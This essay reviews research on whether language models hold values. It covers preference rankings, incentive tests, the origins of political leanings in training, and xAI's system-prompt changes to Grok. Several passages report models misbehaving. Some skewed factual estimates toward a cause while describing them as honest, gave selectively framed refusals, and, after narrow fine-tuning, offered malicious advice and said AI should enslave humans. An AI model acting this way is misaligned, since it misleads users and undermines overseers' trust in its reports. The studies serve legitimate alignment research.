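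Ajayi and colleagues built 100 of these ladders with seven levels each, and compared every level with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against a statement only if the model never chose a higher level less often than the one below it. Without written reasoning, ladders passed 41.3% of the time with the full-size GPT-5.4, 54.1% with the smaller Mini and 25.3% with Nano, the smallest. With reasoning, the rates rose to 58.6%, 74.3% and 58.2%. The researchers conclude that earlier claims of coherence may have been overstated, and that time to reason matters more than model size.

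The researchers acknowledge that the standard is severe, because one small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a model that got each step right 95% of the time would pass about 74% of ladders, and a model with 86% accuracy per step would pass about 40%. GPT-5.4's preferences are therefore far from random, but they reverse often enough between neighboring steps that a user could not safely predict its choice in a slightly altered case.

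*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the earlier claim. In the study, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences, and preference cycles became rarer as capability rose. This is compatible with the result on ladders, because a model can rank existing items consistently and still handle small variations on them poorly. The variations matter more for an ideology, which has to guide its followers on new cases.

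### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model's ranking works like a set of desires, the model should work harder for a chance to bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first used the pairwise method to rank outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The 28 resulting rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used to fit them, and the least accurate predicted 88.9%.

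*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, describes the models' rankings. Much of their content was sensible, such as saving more lives rather than fewer and elephants rather than cockroaches. But the models also rated people from sub-Saharan Africa much more valuable than western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims much more valuable than Christians.

Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who did not see the promised outcomes, decided which entry was better in each of 8,400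 pairs.

They ran other comparisons through the same process to check that it could detect better or worse work. The table gives the share of decided contests won by the entry written under the first condition, so 50% means no difference.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Prompt that urges effort against the ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
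| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

Promising an outcome that a model preferred did not reliably improve any model's work on any of the four tasks. Urging effort improved it in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models had room to improve, because entries written for a highly ranked outcome were no better than entries written under the ordinary prompt, and urging had easily beaten those. A larger gap in utility between the two promised outcomes did not help either. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a contest with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also tried letting the models reason first on the essays, and it made no difference.

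This is strong evidence against a large motivating effect in these models. The interval still allows an average advantage of up to about four percentage points, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost. An author's reply to a reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* also limits the claim to preferences found through paired choices. A model's liking for a task itself could still affect how well it does that task.

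It is less clear that the models lack values. A conscientious civil servant drafts equally careful briefs for a minister she admires and one she despises because her professional rules require it. Developers train assistants to do good work for whoever asks, so that training should produce work of equal quality. The work did get worse when the prize was harmful. For the harmful prizes, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and they removed outright refusals before the comparison. An aversion reinforced by training seems to have affected effort, while the preferences found in the rankings did not.

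### Advice and refusals

To judge whether a chatbot carries an ideology, it may be better to examine the advice it gives and the requests it declines than the effort it makes. These are the closest equivalents to what a priest recommends, condemns and leaves out, which is how he spreads a faith. His sermons on the doctrines he cares about need not be better written than his others.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models act on the preferences they report. They had five unnamed models from two developers choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give to. They compared the ranking from the models' choices with the ranking from their advice, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match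 exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model. When the models instead divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients, it was between 0.80 and 0.91. The researchers had not told the models to act on their preferences.

Models also refused to advise more often when a question involved recipients they ranked low. The correlation between preference and willingness to answer ranged from 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing depending on the recipient's rank. With the highest-ranked recipients, they nearly always said the choice was personal to the user. They appealed to neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked recipients, compared with 1% or 2% for the highest. A user who saw only one of these refusals would have no reason to suspect a preference.

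The models' preferences had little effect on the quality of their work. When a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly win money for a recipient, two of the five models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's result and suggests that a model's preferences affect what it recommends much more than how well it performs tasks.

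The near-perfect correlation with advice may only show that models answered the same question twice, since "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I give to?" are nearly the same question when both options are worthy causes. Preferences transfer less well to settings that look different. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' choices in the final rounds of games with predictions from preferences they had stated elsewhere. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the models earned for themselves. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in simple allocation games, but chose differently when the task was presented differently, for example with its social context hidden.

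A model gives up nothing by recommending a favourite charity, so the recommendation is weak evidence that it is committed to a value. A refusal is slightly stronger evidence, since developers train models to be helpful. A better test makes the model choose between acting on a value and giving the user something they explicitly requested.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, built tests of this kind, in which the user wants an accurate answer. In one, a model had to estimate a quantity that nobody knows, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. If the estimate was above a threshold, they would donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. In other runs the good cause required a low estimate. The threshold was the median of the model's own answers without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good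 side half the time. Betley and colleagues measured bias as

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of answers on the good side. The most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 0.8, which means that about 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

The giraffe question is artificial, and the bias was about as high when the only consequence was that the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked. Other questions were closer to ordinary use. Claude models gave a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user named a rival. When users asked for research on whether to take a less interesting job, Claude models presented the literature as more favourable to moving if the new job was at Anthropic than if the user would be leaving Anthropic.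 GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI on the bubble question, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models first, so the results are not a fair ranking of developers.

These results meet the commitment test better than the donation advice does, because the models put another value ahead of accuracy. They also show a model favouring one side through its choice and framing of evidence, much as an ideological newspaper can mislead readers with accurate articles. The effects were often small, though, and adding the system prompt from Anthropic's Claude service often greatly reduced the bias on the giraffe task. Betley and colleagues also report an exploratory experiment in which models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The apparent conflict with Zhou and Ackerman may arise because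 completing a transfer directly helps its recipient, whereas an essay does nothing for the cause attached to the prize.

Advice can also carry a recognisable doctrine. *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026), an informal forum post, describes asking seven models where to give money and which jobs are morally best. Their answers resembled the recommendations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. On careers, they did so only when the author told the models to pick an answer despite disagreement. The test used just two questions and one person's judgment of the answers, but it bears more directly on ideology than a ranking of charities does, because the advice on careers and giving followed the same general view of what people owe to others. Such advice may not change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*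 (2026) reports an experiment in which people gave £25.80 on average after advice from a language model and £30.40 with no advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

Models seem reluctant to displease the people they answer. When Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, all of them tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. A model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The models also tended to avoid requests for ethical judgments. Avoiding these questions may keep users happy, but it does not make the models look very committed to the values they report.

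### Whether a model's reasons match its choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested how much a model's explanations of its decisions reveal about what it values. Models chose between two drugs, policies or software packages, each scored low, medium or high on four qualities. For policies, these were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. After each choice, the model named the quality that had mattered most.

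From 400 of these problems, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each quality. They multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that quality to find which quality contributed most to the choice. Say a model gives effectiveness a weight of 0.9 and compliance a weight of 0.5, and option B is two levels better on effectiveness and one level better on compliance. Effectiveness contributes 1.8 and compliance 0.5, so the model's stated reason for choosing B should be effectiveness.

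Freedman and Toni's estimated weights predicted a model's choice on new problems 80.4% of the time, but the reason the model gave matched the one calculated from the weights only 61% of the time. For policies, the figures were 83% and 70%. Even 61% is unimpressive, because at most three of the four qualities could favour the chosen option, and a guess among those would often be right. Some of the mismatches, though, may come from errors in the estimated weights rather than from the model.

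Betley and colleagues found a more serious mismatch in the reasoning that models write before they answer. On the giraffe task, Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for the good side, while Claude models repeatedly wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one run, where an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while describing its estimates as honest.

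A model's explanations are therefore a poor guide to the values behind its choices. A pattern across many choices is much better evidence of whether it carries an ideology, as it is for people. These tests also weaken the idea that a model only reports values and never acts on them, because the models' choices were more consistent than their reports.

### Three accounts of what holding a value is

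People who accept these findings can still disagree about whether models hold values, because they disagree about what holding a value involves. According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives roughly this definition and applies it to language models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's view that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Simon Goldstein, who worked on *AI Revealed Preferences*, has also worked with Lederman on applying interpretationism to language models.

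An interpretationist looks for the set of desires that makes the most sense of everything a model does. A strong desire to save Nigerians rather than Belgians would explain the model's paired choices, but it would also predict better essays when the reward was saving Nigerian lives, and the essays did not improve. A more plausible set contains a strong desire to do the requested task well, a dislike of helping harmful causes, and weaker preferences that show when the task calls for a judgment. On this reading, models hold some values, but not everything in their rankings is one of them, because a model can rank one thing above another without wanting to do anything for the one it ranks higher.

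*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* argues that beliefs and desires can be useful explanations of a model's behaviour even if a mechanical description of the network would also explain it. This answers the usual objection that the mechanical description makes it unnecessary to mention desires. The argument seems right, since a complete account of the brain would not show that people want nothing. But whether we should attribute desires to a model then depends on how well they predict its behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

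In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to a player in twenty questions who never picks an object. Each answer rules out some objects, and at the end the player names one that fits all the answers. They argue that a chatbot likewise keeps a range of possible characters open, which the conversation narrows, and never commits to one. On this view, any values belong to the character that a given conversation brings out.

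Role-play explains well why telling a model that it was a world-class writer improved its essays when a preferred outcome did not. The prompt changed the character to a better writer, who would write better essays whatever the outcome. The reversals on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders also fit, since different questions could bring out slightly different characters. Role-play explains less well why the models' rankings varied so little. Slama and colleagues got nearly the same order from two different methods, which suggests that the default assistant is a fairly fixed character. Ajayi and colleagues also cite newer research that traces such characters to stable patterns inside the network, so they are more than surface behavior.

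If this account is correct, a model stays committed to its values only as long as it plays the same role. It may express those values consistently, and users may take them seriously, as an audience might with an actor who plays the same preacher every night. But an operator who can change the role can also change the message, despite the model's commitment to it.

The third possibility is that models only match patterns. A model may link some countries with poverty and foreign aid because its training text does, and may choose them in a question about saving lives for that reason alone. This would explain why rankings are consistent and why donation advice follows them, since both draw on the same associations. It would also explain why incentives fail. In training text, writing that follows a plea for effort is probably better on average, but the name of a charity beside an essay competition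 does not indicate how good the entries are. Slama and colleagues similarly say that their own results probably reflect associations learned in training and not the pursuit of goals.

Claude's giraffe estimates are harder to explain in this way. The models raised their estimates when the good cause needed a high number and lowered them when it needed a low one, so an association between good causes and low numbers can't be the reason. A defender could answer that the training text contains plenty of people talking themselves into a convenient figure, and that the model is copying them. But if copying can produce conduct that adjusts to serve a particular end in a new situation, it has much of the effect of a value, and the commitment test covers only conduct.

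Looking inside the network might help decide between these accounts. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple program to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and it worked better in larger models. But *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* explains that such a program may detect only that a task is a maths problem, which the model happens to like. The post proposes testing this by changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. A signal that represents value should then change with the model's preferences, while one that only describes the task should stop predicting its choices.

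## Where a model's leaning comes from

A model may have a stable leaning and act on it and still only be passing on someone else's message. People who regard AI systems as instruments usually argue for this from origin:

1. Everything a model outputs derives from its training data and its training.
2. People chose the data and the training.
3. A model's message is therefore the message of those people.

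If this argument is sound, no model's leaning could have an independent origin, and examining particular cases would be unnecessary.

### What derivation can show

Everything a model outputs comes from its data and training, apart from the prompt and some randomness in the choice of words. But people who carry an ideology also get their ideas from others. A court preacher learned his doctrine from seminary teachers, who learned it from older books, and he did not choose the faith his parents taught him. If taking ideas from others were enough to make someone an instrument, every priest and party activist would be one.

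A defender of the argument could reply that an adult preacher can compare his doctrine with other things he knows and reject parts of it. This is a real difference, but it concerns what he does with his ideas and not where he got them.

The claim that people chose the data and the training is ambiguous. Developers choose collections of text without reading everything in them. They also choose the training, but it may not produce the views they intended, just as a daughter whose parents send her to a convent school may still leave it a communist. The conclusion follows only if the developers also chose the message.

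A model's leaning can have three origins. A developer may have chosen it, for example by writing sample answers that favour it. The model may have inherited it from text whose authors held it, in which case the message is theirs rather than the developer's. Or training may have produced it as a side effect, without anyone choosing it or the data expressing it. Only a chosen leaning makes the model its developer's instrument in the relevant sense.

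### Models from different countries and companies

If developers choose their models' leanings, models from different developers should differ in ways that match their makers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, tested this on 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, without mentioning ideology. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourable the writer seemed towards the figure. They also tagged each figure with the causes that person supported or opposed, to compare how models treated groups such as nationalists and environmentalists.

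Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. Buyl and colleagues compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The figures the American models favoured more were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured more were mainly Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

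Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures with progressive causes than xAI's Grok, which was more favourable to defenders of national sovereignty. But the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok more than Gemini. That is odd if models mirror their creators' politics, since xAI promoted Grok as an alternative to liberal chatbots. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects may be relatively small in isolation (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

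The study can't show whether a model's leaning comes from its company's intentions or from its training data. The comparison between American and Chinese models varies the company and the language together. Comparing Gemini with Grok in English keeps the language the same, but a difference between them could still come from the companies' instructions to raters, their selection of text, or both. A Chinese company that collected the text easiest to obtain in China might produce much the same model as one that set out to please the government. Buyl and colleagues say they did not aim to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little. A smaller uncertainty is that each model rated its own writing. The researchers corrected for models that give generous ratings overall, but not for a model that rates praise of one side as neutral.

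The differences within one model are more informative. The same models described figures aligned with China more favourably when prompted in Chinese, and the West more critically when prompted in Russian. Each model has the same developer and the same weights whatever the language of the prompt. The developer could have trained the model to take different sides in different languages, but the model more likely picked up these differences from the text in each language, as Alali and colleagues suggested for Turkish. The study's title therefore attributes more to the creators than its evidence supports.

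### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came closer to separating the origins by comparing base models with the assistants built from them. They used seven pairs of small open models, three Western and four Chinese. Each test described a dispute between two countries. For example, one country's military aircraft entered the other's airspace, and the other shot it down. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept the 31 scenarios where most models answered the two questions consistently.

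The researchers measured preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so zero means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on favouring China, which is not distinguishable from zero. The assistant version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to one. Alibaba had already trained the base model on a large amount of Chinese text, so that text does not easily explain the change.

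Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, the exception being 01.AI's Yi. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as six to one an eighth of the time, so the direction of the shifts alone is weak evidence. A test that also counted their size was significant (p = 0.032), but Qwen was the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China after post-training.

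Even Qwen's large shift does not show that Alibaba wanted it. Bladon and Bent point out that training for helpfulness or harmlessness could change a preference between countries as a side effect. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen most favoured Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, and least favoured Bretherland, which sounds English. A developer who wanted favourable answers about China had no reason to include Zhaodong in a list of approved answers, so the preference had spread beyond what such a list would cover. The base models may also have had preferences that this test didn't bring out.

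### Political text in the training data

Qwen's preference between countries may be a special case, because there is good evidence that models inherit some of their political leaning on domestic policy. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the training data of three open model families (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). They then used two language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

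| Collection and its use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, late pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Sample answers (OLMo 3, post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs (OLMo 3, post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

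The classifiers may themselves lean left and label some progressive text as neutral. In tests against human labels, they missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

Ceron and colleagues also scored the data on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, by the formula

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. Sixty documents in favour and 40 against would give 0.2. They compared these scores with the models' own positions on 239 statements from European voting guides, and found a correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already present in most of the base models. It covers only eight issues and doesn't prove that the text caused the positions, but it is hard to see what else would give a base model a position on migration.

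Ceron and colleagues picked models whose training data did not overlap, but the stances expressed in the data were still very similar. This is a problem for the argument from origin. If three developers can choose different text and end up with much the same politics, their choice of text gives them little control over the message. At least one developer has also said it did not want this result. Meta announced in 2025 that leading models had historically leaned left and that it aimed to remove the bias from its own.

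Bladon and Bent found that base models were nearly neutral, while Ceron and colleagues found base models that leaned to one side. The results are compatible, since training text can mostly support environmental protection without favouring France over Indonesia in a border dispute. But they rule out a single explanation of where all of a model's opinions come from.

### Which stage of training sets a model's values

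Researchers call training on sample answers supervised fine-tuning, and the later training on judgments between answers preference optimisation. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout both stages and put 550 questions to them, on topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o judged how strongly each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers measured drift as

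M = v(end) − v(start)

where v is the average probability of one stance, such as neutrality.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models quickly, and the direction depended on the sample answers. Fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its neutrality on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed its neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Preference optimisation with a standard dataset usually did less, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

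Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's effect to the answers it contains from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to avoid taking sides. A developer that uses WildChat to teach its model to converse may therefore inherit a neutrality that OpenAI chose.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's leaning comes mainly from pretraining. The researchers studied ten reward models, which developers build from existing language models. They asked for one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and recorded the score for every word in the vocabulary. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love"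 and "friends". The difference appeared even when one developer had used the same preference data for both, and it was already present in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma.

Both groups of reward models favored some values that psychologists associate with liberals and some that they associate with conservatives. Llama's also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma's ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The result still matters for the argument from origin, because a reward model is supposed to transmit the raters' preferences, and these also transmitted preferences from their base models that the raters had never expressed.

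A standard formula, which Christian and colleagues set out, explains how this can happen. In the ideal case, training a model π₀ to earn rewards r produces a model

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, β sets how strongly rewards count, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for answer a by the formula for answer b removes Z:

π(a|x) / π(b|x) = [π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)] · exp(β [r(x, a) − r(x, b)])

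Suppose that before this stage a model is three times as likely to give the left-leaning answer to some question as the right-leaning one. If the two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential equals one and the odds remain three to one. To make the odds even, the right-leaning answer would need a reward higher by ln 3 / β. Raters who ignore politics and reward only clear writing therefore do not change the model's political leaning.

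This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the better and worse answers in standard preference data usually expressed nearly the same values. When they made artificial pairs that differed in values, preference optimisation did change the model. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two versions of OLMo 3. A preference for harmless options appeared during preference optimisation in the version whose pairs compared an assistant's conduct, but not in the one whose pairs compared good and bad reasoning. The effect seems to depend more on how the paired answers differ than on whether the stage is called preference optimisation.

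The most controlled comparison comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers, such as 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans, and made training sets in which one group's answers formed anything from 0% to 100% of the examples. They gave 11 copies of a Llama model different starting preferences, then trained each copy again on new mixtures. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture could bring any copy back to agreeing equally with both parties. Direct preference optimisation, another common training method, kept more of the old preference. With this method, a copy with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance.

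The three studies conflict very little. Supervised fine-tuning can overwrite earlier values on the topics it covers, while preference optimisation tends to preserve the values the model already had. Christian and colleagues traced what survives preference training. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so supervised fine-tuning can be said to "dominate" only in comparison with preference optimisation, the other post-training stage.

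Studies disagree about which way base models lean politically. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found base models further right than the assistants made from them, whereas Ceron and colleagues found that most of the base models they tested were already in line with left-leaning data. The studies used different models and questions, which may fully explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it does.

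### What training for neutrality leaves in place

A developer can also choose neutrality. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined how that choice affects what a model learned in pretraining by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta had post-trained. The base version took no consistent political side. It completed a sentence about Medicare for All by calling the policy a disaster, and one about abortion access by calling it a right. The Instruct version answered such prompts with a list of perspectives.

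To look inside the network, Tam used a probe, a simple program that learns to predict something from internal activity. She had trained it on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, using the activity at one of the network's 32 layers. The result is a direction ω that separates the parties, and any text then gets a score

s = h · ω

where h is the list of 4,096 numbers that describes the network's state. Positive scores are Republican and negative ones Democratic. A random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time.

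Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science. The base version's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 and the Instruct version's from −0.011 to 0.388, so post-training cut the range to less than a quarter. The base version's highest score came from one prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. But the standard deviation, which depends less on single prompts, also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07.

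She cautions that the probe was trained on the Instruct version, so scores from the base version can show how widely its states vary along the probe's direction, but they can't be read as Republican or Democratic. Some of the compression may therefore be unrelated to politics.

Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact but cut its connection to the text. In one experiment, she added directions associated with partisan rhetoric to the network's state while it wrote. The base version's text became partisan and the Instruct version's stayed balanced, although the scores moved equally in both. The scores had to move equally, because adding a fixed direction to h changes the score, h · ω, by the same amount in any network, so their movement doesn't support her conclusion. Her better evidence is that the probe could separate the parties in the Instruct version at all,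 and that in her earlier work, pushing that version along the whole direction made it write partisan text. This shows that an assistant can retain partisan structure while giving neutral answers. It is weaker evidence that the structure is the same one the base model had, and it comes from one small model.

If Tam is right, the part of a model's message that its developer chose can differ from the part it inherited from its training text. Meta chose the balanced lists, but the partisan voices came from the training text.

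### Leanings that nobody chose

The hardest cases for the argument from origin are leanings that training produces without anyone intending them. Fulay and colleagues reported a possible case in 2024. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using datasets of science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. They removed the few items with political content. Then they gave the models 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic.

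The reward models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but it reversed on taxes and the death penalty. To check whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely shared similar wording, the researchers trained a very simple model using only short runs of words. Shared wording seemed to explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three, and the researchers left the cause open.

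Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training models to be harmless and honest unavoidably gives them a left-wing lean. He thinks that harmlessness favours values that liberals emphasise, such as fairness and the avoidance of harm, over authority, loyalty and tradition, and that honesty means accepting expert consensus that parts of the right reject, on matters such as climate change.

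Hagendorff's argument may explain part of the lean, but it does not show that the lean is inevitable. Accepting the scientific consensus does not commit anyone to a view of labour unions, and the argument does not predict that training for truth would favour the right on taxes. Google also trains Gemini to be harmless, yet Gemini nearly always presented both sides in the Washington Post's test. Hagendorff also assumes that the bias comes from post-training rather than the pretraining text, but Ceron and colleagues' results on base models contradict this.

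Those later results suggest another explanation for what Fulay and colleagues saw. Their reward models were built on Pythia, whose training text contained about two and a half times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. If reward models keep the values of the models they are built on, as Christian and colleagues found, training on apolitical facts may have brought out a lean that was already there. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The lean would then be inherited, though the developer still would not have asked for it.

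Model size may also play a part. Fulay and colleagues usually found a stronger lean in larger models, and *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when comparing models' answers with German parties' positions. Developers build larger models to make them more capable, not to move them left. But larger models might only be reproducing the politics of their training text more faithfully.

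The amplification that Liu and colleagues measured is a clearer case of a side effect. When more than half of the training answers came from one party, the model usually agreed with that party on an even larger share of the questions. Some of this is expected if a model always gives its most probable answer, since a 60% majority in the data could then win every time. But the effect remained when the researchers used the model's full probabilities. It was weaker when training ended with a method that rewards the model's own sampled answers, and weaker still when the model reasoned before answering. A developer could therefore unintentionally strengthen the partisan leaning a model gets from its data by switching training methods for technical reasons.

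Training can also produce attitudes on subjects that the examples never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and others trained models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The models had apparently learned something about the character of someone who would write insecure code without being asked, as well as how to write it.

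Opinions about who should rule are part of an ideology, and here training on programming exercises led the models to express them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the broad effect of such narrow training varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the training could predict how well or badly it would behave on particular questions afterwards. This suggests that narrow training draws on tendencies the network already had from pretraining, even when the training has a different purpose.

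### Keeping a leaning that nobody chose

The argument from origin therefore fails as a general proof, since people can choose a model's data and training without choosing its message. Its defenders could still revise it, because a developer that tests its model, finds a leaning and releases the model anyway has accepted that leaning. The developer has then made a decision about what users read, even though it wrote none of the model's answers.

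The revised argument is better because it no longer requires developers to foresee everything that training will do. It covers the left lean of well-known chatbots, which researchers have reported publicly for years, but not a preference for freedom over love that a developer never looked for, or an attitude that appears only in conversations nobody tested. Also, a developer who accepts a leaning has chosen it only if they could have removed it.

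## Whether operators can change what a model says

Whether a developer could have removed a leaning depends on how much control the developer has over the model. Control here means an operator's ability to get the message it wants, graded by what it has to do to get it. The easiest method is to instruct the model, usually in the system prompt. If instructions fail, an operator with access to the model's weights can retrain it, which costs more and takes longer. The last resort is to withdraw the model, which stops the unwanted message along with all other output.

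Control also varies in strength and precision. It is strong if the operator can change the message a lot, and precise if only the intended part changes. A prince who can dismiss his preacher but can't edit the sermons has strong but very imprecise control.

### xAI's instructions to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI has tried openly and repeatedly to change the politics of its chatbot, Grok. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) recounts that xAI's leaders presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke", and promised in 2023 to make it more neutral after an early audit found that it leaned left. According to TechCentral, Musk blamed Grok's training on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense". But most of the changes that became public in 2025 were to the system prompt, which xAI could rewrite in minutes.

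In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's prompt that told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). The company removed it. On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made another unauthorised change, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Neowin, xAI said this person had bypassed its review process, and it promised stricter checks and public copies of its prompts. xAI then restored the earlier version (The Decoder, 2025).

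Instructions evidently give strong control over a model if one employee can use them to change what a chatbot tells the public overnight. These episodes also show that "the developer" may be several people who want different things. In one case, an employee changed the instructions and the company's leaders learned of it from users.

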